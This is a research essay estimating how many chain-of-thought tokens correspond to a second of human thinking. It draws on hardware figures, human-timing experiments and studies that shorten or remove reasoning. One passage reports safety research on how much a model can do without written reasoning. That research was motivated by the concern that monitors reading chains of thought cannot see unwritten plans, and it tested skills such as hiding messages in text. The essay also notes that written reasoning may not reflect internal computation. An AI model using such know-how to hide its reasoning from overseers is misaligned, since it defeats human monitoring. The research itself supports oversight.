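Reducing memory traffic is worthwhile because chips generating tokens one at a time are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. The 32 billion active parameters occupy 16 gigabytes at four bits each. Fetching them takes about 28 microseconds even at the rack's full memory speed of 576 terabytes per second, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.3 microseconds. If the rack served only one person's chain of thought, its arithmetic units would therefore be idle about 99% of the time.

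Operators therefore serve many people at once, so each fetch produces a token for all of them. In Epoch AI's calculation, output rises until a rack has about 870 simultaneous users with 8,000-token prompts, but only until it has about 130 with 25,000-token prompts. Operators can also use the idle arithmetic units to process new prompts. A third technique, speculative decoding, uses a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the guesses in a single forward pass, wasting the work it does on wrong ones. Speculative decoding can triple the speed of writing, and with it one pass no longer produces exactly one token.

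Even with these techniques, the chips fall well short of their rated speed. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, and found that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per step. It then estimated the total output that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025. These chips have a combined rating of about 4.2e22 FLOP/s, so the estimate can be converted to output per 1e15 FLOP/s, or one brain's worth of chip capacity.

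| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all chips | Output tokens per second per 1e15 FLOP/s of rated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 470 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 140 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 12 |

These rates are far below the simple formula's 15,600 tokens per second, and the lowest is close to a language rate. However, much of the capacity goes into reading the long prompts. A chain of thought with a short prompt requires little of this reading, but this also leaves less work to fill the idle time.

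Training estimates like Cotra's count the FLOP a model performs, so idle chips don't affect them. Estimates of what inference costs have to include idle time, because someone pays for the chips either way. Carlsmith's brain figure leaves out idle time, since he assumed that memory and communication would always keep up with the arithmetic. They often don't when researchers simulate brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the connections between chips. Carlsmith describes an earlier simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who had no room to store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

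### Throughput and clock speed

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, the AI researcher Ege Erdil argued that a chip does nothing useful in a single clock cycle. He was responding to a popular claim that AI thinks many orders of magnitude faster than humans, which some people infer because synapses fire 1 to 100 times per second while a graphics chip runs through about a billion cycles per second. On Nvidia's A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model performs about 200 of these in sequence for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds and limits a single chain to about 50 tokens per second. Some services are now much faster, including the one in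 prerat's post that generates 750 tokens per second, but that is still far below a million times human speed.

Erdil proposed comparing throughput, the amount of computation per second. By this measure, a brain estimated at 1e15 FLOP/s matches one H100, the best Nvidia chip at the time, but uses 20 watts instead of 700. Such a brain could run the leading models of the day at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, given his estimate that they used 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per token. He concluded that models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although developers could run many of them in parallel. On this estimate, humanity's total throughput is 8e24 FLOP/s. The GB200 and GB300 chips in Epoch AI's calculation would be equivalent to about 42 million people, if one accepts their rating for low-precision, four-bit arithmetic.

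One commenter thought that Erdil's own figure of 50 tokens per second supported the opposite conclusion. It amounts to about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 per hour, at least 100 times what a human developer usually writes. The commenter admitted that the models of the time produced little besides boilerplate. Erdil answered that speed means little without quality. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but he would still call it the faster thinker on any nontrivial task. He added that a machine's speed advantage depends heavily on the task. By his estimate, a language model writes about 20 times as fast as a person types, while a computer multiplies numbers at least ten billion times as fast as a person.

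It is fair to compare how fast a model and a person write code of equal quality, because the code is what the customer wants. The tokens in a chain of thought are only a means to an answer, so producing them quickly is no advantage if a person reaches the same answer in far fewer steps. On this point, Erdil's objection is stronger for reasoning models than for the models he had in mind.

Converting by throughput ignores the order of the work. With 200 matrix multiplications per token, a 20,000-token chain contains 4 million sequential steps. An engineer who commented on the post put the brain's speed at about 1,000 steps per second. At that rate, a brain would need 67 minutes to perform as many sequential steps, but only 4 seconds to perform as many FLOP. The 67 minutes is not a serious estimate, because a matrix multiplication and the firing of a neuron are very different kinds of step.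 But the 4-second figure depends on treating the brain's highly parallel work as interchangeable with the model's more sequential work, which may be wrong.

Another commenter suggested comparing how long people and models take on problems that both can solve, and estimated that the language models of the time were 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Erdil said that in 1997, by contrast, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only when given orders of magnitude more time. At 50 tokens per second, the 20,000-token chain takes 6 minutes 40 seconds to write. If it solves a problem that takes a person ten minutes, each second of the person's thinking corresponds to 33 tokens, which differs from the rates based on reading speed and the central brain estimate.

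## Experiments that time people and count tokens on the same problems

A task rate is the number of tokens a model writes on a problem divided by the seconds a person needs for it. Calculating it requires no assumptions about inner speech or the brain's computing power. Since 2025, cognitive scientists have run several experiments that measure both on the same problems. They wanted to know whether the same problems are hard for people and models, so they mostly report correlations, which don't show how many tokens correspond to one second.

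### Seven kinds of problem

Most of this research builds on *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025). An early version covered four kinds of reasoning problem, and the published study covers seven. De Varda told MIT News, in *The cost of thinking*, that he timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem.

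*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) later reused the problems and describe them in more detail. The table covers six of the seven kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Task | Problems | People | Human accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Work out a sum | 84 | 60 (both formats) | 96.0% | 100% |
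| Arithmetic in words | Work out a sum written in words | 84 | 60 (both formats) | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | Reason from premises to a conclusion | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100% |
| Formal logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100% |
| Relational reasoning | Compare two things through their relations to others | 86 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short everyday stories | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

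The seventh kind consists of 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). A person sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The data include 4,091 human attempts at these puzzles.

The main model was DeepSeek-R1. Five other open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, served as a check. The token counts cover only the chain of thought, not the final answer, and each model's count is in its own tokens. Researchers in this area usually take logarithms of the token counts and the times in seconds before calculating a correlation, so that a doubling has the same weight for short and long problems.

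A correlation of 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no such trend. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the headline results for DeepSeek-R1 as an average of 0.57 among problems of the same kind and 0.97 among the seven kinds. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89 for the correlations within individual kinds.

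Within a single kind of problem, the correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in how long people take on, say, one syllogism compared with another. The correlation of 0.97 compares different kinds of problems. It comes from only seven points, each an average over many problems, which removes most of the noise. The points also cover a wide range, from arithmetic, which took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, to ARC, which took the most of both. A forecaster who knows only that a problem is an ARC puzzle can therefore predict roughly how much time and how many tokens it will take, but would struggle to say which ARC puzzles will take the most. When Wang ranked the ARC puzzles by human time and by tokens, the correlations for five reasoning models were only 0.16 to 0.30.

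### Why a correlation is not an exchange rate

Multiplying all of a model's token counts by the same number changes its tokens per second of human time but not the correlation between tokens and time. Suppose one problem takes people 5 seconds and another takes them 50. Model A writes 200 tokens for the first and 2,000 for the second, while model B writes 1,000 and 10,000. Both models' token counts rise tenfold, as human time does, so both correlate perfectly with it. The correlation would also be perfect for a hundred problems if tokens stayed proportional to time. But A writes 40 tokens per second of human time and B writes 200. If the two models are the same size, F is also five times as high for B.

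A perfect correlation between logarithms doesn't even guarantee that a model has a single rate. It only requires a power law:

**Tokens = a × seconds^b**

The rate is then a × seconds^(b − 1). If b is 1, as for models A and B, tokens are proportional to time and the rate equals a for problems of any length. If model C writes 200 tokens for the 5-second problem and 20,000 for the 50-second problem, its exponent is 2 and its rate rises from 40 to 400 tokens per second, but its correlation is still perfect.

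Even a perfect correlation doesn't determine the exponent b, which has a large effect when a forecaster extrapolates from short problems to long ones. For a model with a rate of 40 tokens per second on ten-second problems, the rate on a task that takes a person eight hours would be 40 if b is 1, about 8 if b is 0.8, and about 2,100 if b is 1.5.

Wang warns that raw seconds and tokens are not directly comparable, and analyses only relative changes within people and within models. Hu and Wang plot seconds and tokens on separate scales, so the curves for people and models lie close together however many tokens correspond to a second of human thinking.

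### Six models on the same moderation decisions

Six models made the same decisions in Davidson's experiment, so it shows how much the rate varies between models. Davidson created 210,000 artificial social media posts that differed in slurs, topics, users, replies and number of likes. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Davidson measured their response time up to the first click on the screen. The models received images of the same pairs.

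The average number of reasoning tokens per decision ranged from 304 for OpenAI's o3 to 2,101 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B. Since the human times are the same for all the models, Qwen used about seven times as many tokens per second of human time as o3, however long people took. Calculating the actual rates requires the average human time, which the table assumes is 10 seconds for illustration. If people took 20 seconds, the figures in the last two columns would be halved.

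| Model | Active parameters | Mean reasoning tokens per decision | Tokens per second, if a decision takes 10 seconds | F (FLOP per subjective second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Undisclosed | 304 | 30 | – |
| Kimi-VL 16B | 3 billion | 414 | 41 | 2.5e11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.8 billion | 781 | 78 | 5.9e11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 898 | 90 | – |
| Grok 4 | Undisclosed | 1,600 | 160 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 billion | 2,101 | 210 | 3.8e12 |

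The models differ more in F than in token count because Qwen also uses more parameters per token than Kimi-VL. Qwen's F is 15 times as high, although both models are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

Even without a measured decision time, these token counts are hard to reconcile with the conversions based on speech or on brain computation. At 3.3 tokens per second, the speed of conversation, Qwen's 2,101 tokens would correspond to more than ten minutes per pair, and a participant would have needed about 2 hours 40 minutes for all 15. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, Kimi-VL's compute rate is about 167,000 tokens per second, and people would have had to decide in 2.5 milliseconds for its task rate to be that high. The task rates must lie between these extremes, at least for this type of decision.

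The data also suggest that tokens are not proportional to human time. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people couldn't just pick the more offensive word, and they took 31% longer. The models' chains of thought grew more, by between 51% (Gemini) and 306% (Qwen). So on these harder pairs, Gemini's tokens per human second rose by about 15%, and Qwen's roughly tripled.

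Fitting a power law to this contrast gives an exponent of about 1.5 for Gemini and 5.1 for Qwen. A second contrast gives similar exponents of 1.4 and 4.6. People took 69% longer on pairs without any slurs than on pairs in which only one post contained a racist slur, while Gemini wrote 109% more tokens and Qwen 1,009% more. Exponents like Qwen's cannot hold over a wide range, because with an exponent of 5, a task that takes people ten times as long would take 100,000 times as many tokens.

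A likelier explanation is that much of the human time is fixed. Davidson notes that response times include reading, attention and movement as well as deliberation. Suppose people take 10 seconds on an easy pair, spending 8 on reading and clicking and 2 on weighing up the posts. If a hard pair takes 31% longer and all the extra time goes into weighing up the posts, that part rises from 2 seconds to 5.1, an increase of 155%. This is well within the range of the models' increases, so tokens could be roughly proportional to deliberation time even though they aren't proportional to total time.

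Davidson also estimated that, across individual decisions, a 1% longer chain goes with 0.09% to 0.28% more human time, depending on the model. The correlation for individual decisions is only 0.15 to 0.19. Because the slopes of the two possible regressions multiply to the square of the correlation, 1% more human time would predict only about 0.1% to 0.4% more tokens, not the 3.6% to 11% obtained by inverting the first slope. Most of the variation in each quantity is unrelated to the other, so neither slope can serve as the exponent for converting between tokens and time.

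Averaging removes much of that variation. Grouping the decisions by their combination of slurs raises the correlation to between 0.85 and 0.93. With random groups of the same sizes, the correlation stays about as low as for single decisions, so the increase depends on grouping pairs of similar difficulty.

### Reading time and failed attempts

Reading time is easier to estimate in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026). Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for some observations. In this experiment, 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two hypotheses better explained what happened in between. Each person answered 40 of the 160 questions.

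The whole session, including any instructions and practice, took 9.2 minutes on average, so people spent an average of at most 13.8 seconds on each of the 40 questions. Any chain of more than about 46 tokens, or a couple of sentences, therefore implies a task rate above conversational speed. The questions averaged 33.5 words, which would take 8.4 seconds to read at the 4 words per second used in Cotra's forecast. That would leave at most 5.4 seconds for thinking and pressing a key. A 300-token chain would imply a rate of 22 tokens per second over the full 13.8 seconds and 56 over the remaining 5.4.

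Forecasters should include reading time when estimating what it costs to replace a person on the whole task, because an employer pays for that time, but leave it out when estimating the number of tokens in a second of thinking. The model also reads the question, but it does so before its chain of thought begins, so reading adds FLOP without adding reasoning tokens.

Arthur controlled for question length statistically, since people took more time on longer questions (a correlation of 0.67). After this adjustment, tokens still correlated with human time for all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. The adjustment removes reading time from the correlation, but it doesn't give a number of seconds to subtract from the denominator of a task rate.

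DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model prompted to write out its steps, reached 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. A model may therefore match human times to some degree without being trained to reason.

The length of a single chain is also a noisy measure of how many tokens a model needs for a problem. Arthur ran three models repeatedly on each question, with some randomness in their choice of tokens, and averaged the counts. For gpt-oss-20b, averaging 25 runs raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. The correlations for the other two models rose less, and the rise for DeepSeek-R1 was not significant. A task rate is also better estimated from several runs per problem, because the human times are averages over many people.

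The models' failures also complicate the conversion, mainly on ARC. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 61 of the 298 puzzles for which Wang could score its answer, and QwQ-32B solved 20 of 400. A rate averaged over all the puzzles would mostly measure how much these models write when they fail.

On the same puzzle, Wang also found that people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, probably in part because some people gave up early, whereas the models' failed chains were about 26% longer than their successful ones. In an analysis that combines both groups, the number of tokens per human second is about 1.9 times as high for failures as for successes. The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning. For relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors, whether the models' failed chains were longer than their successful ones depends on how Wang fits the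 data.

The human times on ARC also include manual work. People build their answers by editing a grid, and among failed attempts the median number of edits was 16 in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. A model's chain of thought contains no equivalent of these edits. Including the time spent on them lowers the task rate, while including the models' failures raises it, so an ARC rate would need at least two corrections to be comparable with a rate for arithmetic.

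### The effort setting

Many reasoning models have a setting, usually called reasoning effort, that lets users choose how much the model writes before answering. Hu and Wang tested whether this setting affects how well token counts match human times. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on all the problems from de Varda and colleagues' study except the ARC problems.

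The match hardly changed across the three settings. Correlations among the six kinds of problem were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892, and those within each kind were also nearly the same. If the number of tokens had doubled or tripled at the same time, this would have clearly shown that one model can have several task rates and correlate equally well with people at each.

But the number of tokens barely changed on arithmetic and changed only modestly elsewhere. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts more as an upper limit than as a dial, and that training largely determines how the model distributes its tokens. Their experiment is weak evidence about the rate because, as they note in their methods, a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the chains.

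Other models respond much more strongly to the effort setting. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for the V4.1-Flash model. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increases the average output per problem on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. A person takes the same time either way, so the task rate rises by a factor of 2.5. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, which tests how the presentation of options affects an agent's choices, GPT-5's reasoning cost was almost 30 times as high at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as high at medium effort.

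The two sources show that a task rate means little unless the forecaster states the setting. Neither compares these token counts with human times problem by problem, so they don't show whether the correlation holds under such large changes.

The choice of setting should also take accuracy into account. In DeepSeek's figures, the additional tokens used at the higher effort raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%. A fair comparison would use the effort at which the model is about as accurate as the people being timed. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than people on five of the six kinds of problem in the table above. If it could have matched human accuracy with shorter chains, the rate from those problems would be too high for a conversion at equal accuracy.

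Training can change the rate as well. Hu and colleagues studied distilled models, which had been trained to imitate the chains of thought of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the same models did before distillation. Their token counts also correlated less strongly with human times, averaging 0.34, compared with 0.53 before distillation and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1.

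The paper describes the increase as a constant multiplier. That alone would have left the correlations unchanged, so the distilled models must also have divided their tokens differently among the problems. A forecaster would need to correct both the overall rate and its variation from problem to problem.

### Shared computation or verbosity

Psychologists disagree about why token counts correlate with human times. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the correlation to verbosity learned in training. Developers train models on data that pair harder problems with longer demonstrations, so a model may write more about a hard problem without needing the extra text to solve it.

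Vankov and colleagues varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought, and accuracy barely changed on five of six kinds of problem. They also compared 12 sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

Hu and Wang reached a different conclusion from the larger set of arithmetic problems. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as adding two numbers versus three, or sums with and without carrying. Across both models and all three effort settings, the harder sums took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of the differences were small, though, and the effect of carrying was significant for gpt-oss-120b on sums written in digits but not for the two models combined. It is also easier to get the direction of a difference right than its size, and an exchange rate depends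 only on the size.

De Varda and colleagues replied to Vankov and colleagues that chain length is linked to accuracy and reflects the main dimensions of a problem's complexity. They attributed the long chains that models write for trivial sums such as 2 + 2 to a floor effect, in which length increases with complexity but starts from some minimum. A floor would inflate task rates on very short problems. If a model wrote 100 tokens regardless of the problem and another 40 for each second of human time, its rate would be 140 tokens per second on a one-second sum and 41 on a problem that takes 100 seconds. Fixed human reading time has the opposite effect and lowers the rate on easy problems.

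Two other critics objected more to the interpretation than to the data. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote the effort study, suggested in a separate letter that the written steps might help the model produce its next words without representing its actual computation. According to Hu and Wang's summary of the replies, de Varda and colleagues accepted that more evidence is needed. In their account, de Varda's group maintained that the match shows how people and models allocate effort, and that a chain's length can predict human time even if the chain doesn't faithfully record the computation. De Varda had already told MIT News that the chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language.

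The later experiments make the simplest version of the verbosity explanation less likely. Davidson decided in advance which pairs of posts would be hard, used posts the models couldn't have seen before and set a task with no correct answer. The models still wrote more about the hard pairs. Davidson acknowledges that the models may have learned a general habit of writing at length about close comparisons. Arthur chose abductive problems because their form doesn't indicate how hard they are, whereas a model could learn to recognise difficult types of syllogism by their structure.

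There is also contrary evidence. Goodfire's *reasoning theater* compared a model's internal activity with its written reasoning and found that the text often reads like deliberation that the internal activity doesn't match, especially early in the chain on easier tasks. Expressions such as "Wait", however, did seem to occur when the model was really uncertain. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) studied how people and models respond to 50 made-up words. Items that took people longer also took OpenAI's o4-mini more tokens, but the pattern didn't hold for reasoning models in general.

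A conversion into subjective seconds depends more on whether the tokens are necessary than on whether people and models share a mechanism. A task rate describes how many tokens a model uses on a problem, and it would be correct even if the model had nothing in common with a brain. But if half of the tokens are unnecessary, a developer could remove them without losing accuracy, and both the rate and F would fall by half even though the problem and the person had not changed.

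Correlations cannot separate the tokens a model needs from those it produces habitually, so Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random, running the model several times on each problem and measuring how its chance of a correct answer changes with the budget. If accuracy levels off while the chains keep growing, the tokens beyond that point contribute little to solving the problem.

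## Experiments that remove or shorten the written reasoning

A fixed conversion rate between tokens and seconds assumes that every token in a chain of thought represents about the same amount of thinking. The most direct test is to remove tokens and see what the model can still do. Researchers have forbidden models to write a chain of thought, used a prompt to skip it, blocked words such as "wait", and cut the reasoning off early.

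### Answers with no chain of thought

A model that answers immediately still runs a forward pass over each token of the question before it produces the first token of the answer. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe how much human work this computation can replace. Their post summarises *Think Fast* (June 2026), a paper they wrote with colleagues at Redwood Research and other AI safety groups. They were concerned that developers who read chains of thought to catch dangerous plans can't read reasoning that a model never writes down.

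The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text. The required responses range from a single token to longer answers and several turns of work. For each benchmark, the team chose prompts and output restrictions that kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

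The human time for a question is the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Ward and colleagues used recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and asked it for estimates. They then followed METR's method for time horizons, fitting an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time and finding the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

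For GPT-5.5, the curve crosses 50% at about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Extrapolating back from three minutes at this rate gives a little over 20 seconds for 2023 and one or two seconds for 2019. Ward and colleagues project about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. The trend is similar if they use only measured human times or leave out any one model, and the doubling times for individual subjects range from 246 to 387 days. METR's original study, which let models write out their reasoning on software tasks, found a doubling time of 182 days. The two trends diverge after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most of the later gains came from written reasoning.

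One answer given without written reasoning can therefore stand for about 180 seconds of human thinking. A person talking at a normal pace would say about 600 tokens in that time. If the model's answer is a single token, its task rate is 0.006 tokens per second. If we count only the forward pass that produces this token, F is about 1e9 for a model with 100 billion active parameters, a millionth of the central estimate for the brain. But when there is no chain, almost all the computation goes into tokens that the model reads. If the question is 200 tokens long, the model also runs 200 passes to read it, which raises F to about 2e11.

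GPT-5.5 gets half of the three-minute questions wrong, and some of the benchmarks test factual recall, so the three-minute horizon partly measures memory. But reasoning models rarely have to answer without thinking first. Ward and colleagues suspect that forcing them to do so understates their ability, and they regard their estimate as a lower bound.

Stopping a model from reasoning in writing is also hard. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off DeepSeek-V4-Flash's thinking mode, but the model still wrote at least one explicit inference step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across five models, strict instructions to give only the answer raised compliance from almost zero to about 40% of responses, but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed relatively stable on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. An experiment that only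 switches off a thinking mode may therefore be testing a short chain of thought rather than none.

### Reasoning tokens as a measure of difficulty

*Think Fast* also measures difficulty without relying on human times. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini attempts each question eight times, and the question's difficulty is the fewest reasoning tokens used in a successful attempt. Ward and colleagues drop questions that o3-mini fails all eight times. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, which means that without writing any reasoning, it can answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needs 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

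Dividing 1,500 tokens by three minutes gives about 8 tokens per human second for o3-mini. That is between reading speed and Cotra's upper limit of 10, and far below the 5,000 tokens per second that the central brain estimate gives for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The figure is probably low, because it uses the shortest successful attempt out of eight, which is shorter than a typical one. It is also a ratio between the midpoints of two separately fitted curves rather than an average over questions, and many of the human times are a model's estimates.

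The horizon in tokens doubles every 437 days, compared with 373 days for the horizon in human time. If both reflect the same progress, o3-mini's tokens grow as human time to the power of 373/437, or 0.85. A question that takes a person ten times as long would then take o3-mini about seven times as many tokens. Given the uncertainty in the human-time trend, tokens could also be proportional to human time. The team projects horizons of 25 minutes and about 12,000 tokens for 2030, which still works out at 8 tokens per second.

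### Skipping the thinking stage

Reasoning models usually write their chain of thought in a marked-off block, followed by a worked solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled this block in advance with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to the solution. Their main model had 32 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its solutions still contained step-by-step working, so the method shortened the written reasoning without eliminating it.

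The model used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens across seven benchmarks. On the two formal theorem proving benchmarks, it used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer and was about as accurate as before. Ma and colleagues don't know why accuracy changed so little there. On competition mathematics and coding, the model did worse on a single attempt. It caught up only when it had many attempts and a problem counted as solved if any of them succeeded.

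Skipping the chain looks better when both methods have the same token limit. With 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, a set of American mathematics competition problems, the model got 51.3% right without the chain and 28.9% with it. Much of this gap probably arises because the limit cuts off chains before they reach an answer, since the full chain was ahead on a single attempt with about 3,500 tokens. Ma and colleagues also ran several short attempts in parallel and selected an answer by the model's confidence. On olympiad problems this was slightly more accurate than one full chain (55.8% against 54.1%) and took a ninth of the time. However, they define time as the length of the longest attempt, so it doesn't measure total computation, which depends on the tokens in all the attempts.

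Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, applied the same method to three other reasoning models, and accuracy fell sharply. The table shows their results for the 2024 AIME. The last column divides the average number of tokens by the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, full chain → skipped | Tokens per problem | Tokens per correct answer |
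|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 46.7% | 14,142 → 7,980 | 19,300 → 17,100 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 34.7% | 15,161 → 6,200 | 21,700 → 17,900 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 25.3% | 12,720 → 2,511 | 15,600 → 9,900 |

Qwen3-32B wrote a fifth as many tokens, but its tokens per correct answer fell by only 37%. For the other two models, which kept reasoning despite the prompt, the figure fell by 11% and 17%. The runs prompted to skip reasoning also had a lower token limit (10,000 instead of 32,768), which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Even so, these models needed most of their written reasoning to solve competition problems reliably.

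### Suppressing "wait"

A less drastic approach blocks only certain words. In long chains of thought, words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" often mark the point where a model starts to check its work or try something else. Wang and colleagues collected the most common of these words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B and made it almost impossible for the models to choose them.

QwQ-32B's chains became 16% to 31% shorter on three sets of competition problems, while its accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +4.3 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's became 13% to 16% shorter, with changes of −2.2 to +2.0 points. Each AIME set has only 15 or 30 problems, so changes of a point or two mean little. The loss of accuracy was clearer on questions about images, where the small model Kimi-VL wrote about half as many tokens but lost 3.4 points on average and 7.3 on the hardest of the four benchmarks.

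Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found a 31% reduction in length with no loss of accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, they limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and the model averaged more than 7,000 on AIME problems. Shorter chains were more likely to reach an answer within the limit, and the share of failures due to excessive reflection or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. Finishing more often could have hidden some damage to the reasoning.

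The model also tended to get stuck repeating these words. When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into a response that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. Some of a chain's length may therefore come from self-reinforcing repetition.

However, blocking the words doesn't neatly separate useful tokens from useless ones. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) blocked a longer list of words and found that models could still check their work using other words. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 63.7% to 66.0% on a general reasoning test but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school arithmetic problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME problems.

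### Redundancy in larger models

Later experiments on larger models also found many redundant tokens, especially on easy questions. *ReflCtrl* (2025) weakened the internal activity associated with reflection instead of blocking words. QwQ-32B then used 32% fewer tokens on school arithmetic problems and 21% fewer on harder mathematics, and lost less than 0.4 points on each. Larger models tolerated the change better than smaller ones. *First Try Matters* (2025) offers an explanation. When reasoning models reconsider an answer, they mostly confirm it, which uses many tokens and improves accuracy only marginally. Training on these reflections still helped, so text that is redundant when a model runs may have been useful for training it.

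The largest model in this research is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict R1's final answer. In 215 of 522 chains of thought on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the final answer became predictable only gradually as R1 wrote.

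Goodfire then stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% on MMLU-Redux or 80% on GPQA-Diamond. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond, and kept 97% of the original accuracy on both. When Goodfire tested smaller distilled versions of R1 on the MMLU questions, the answer became predictable later in the chain, so the number of tokens a question requires also depends on the model.

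| Source | Model | Test | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | R1 distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | Six mathematics benchmarks | −31% | +0.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | −31% | +1.3 points |
| Wang and colleagues | QvQ-72B | Four image benchmarks | −21% to −30% | −0.1 to −4.0 points |
| *ReflCtrl* | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | −21% | −0.3 points |
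| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | −68% | Keeps 97% of accuracy |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | −50% | Keeps 97% of accuracy |

How much the chain helps depends heavily on the type of task. In 151 runs on seven benchmarks, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens helped more on problems that require a sequence of inferences than on recall or on tests that models had nearly mastered. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that the chain sometimes did not help on tasks that involve individual characters in a text. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without it on four such tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without it when the prompt included one worked example.

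### Different models on the same questions

Some models write much less than others without any intervention. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (summer 2025) compared models on simple factual questions, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. The average model wrote hundreds of tokens even when asked something as simple as the capital of Australia. On these factual questions, most open-weight models wrote about four times as many tokens as the most concise closed models, and Mistral's Magistral models wrote up to ten times as many. The gap was usually less than a factor of two for mathematics and logic.

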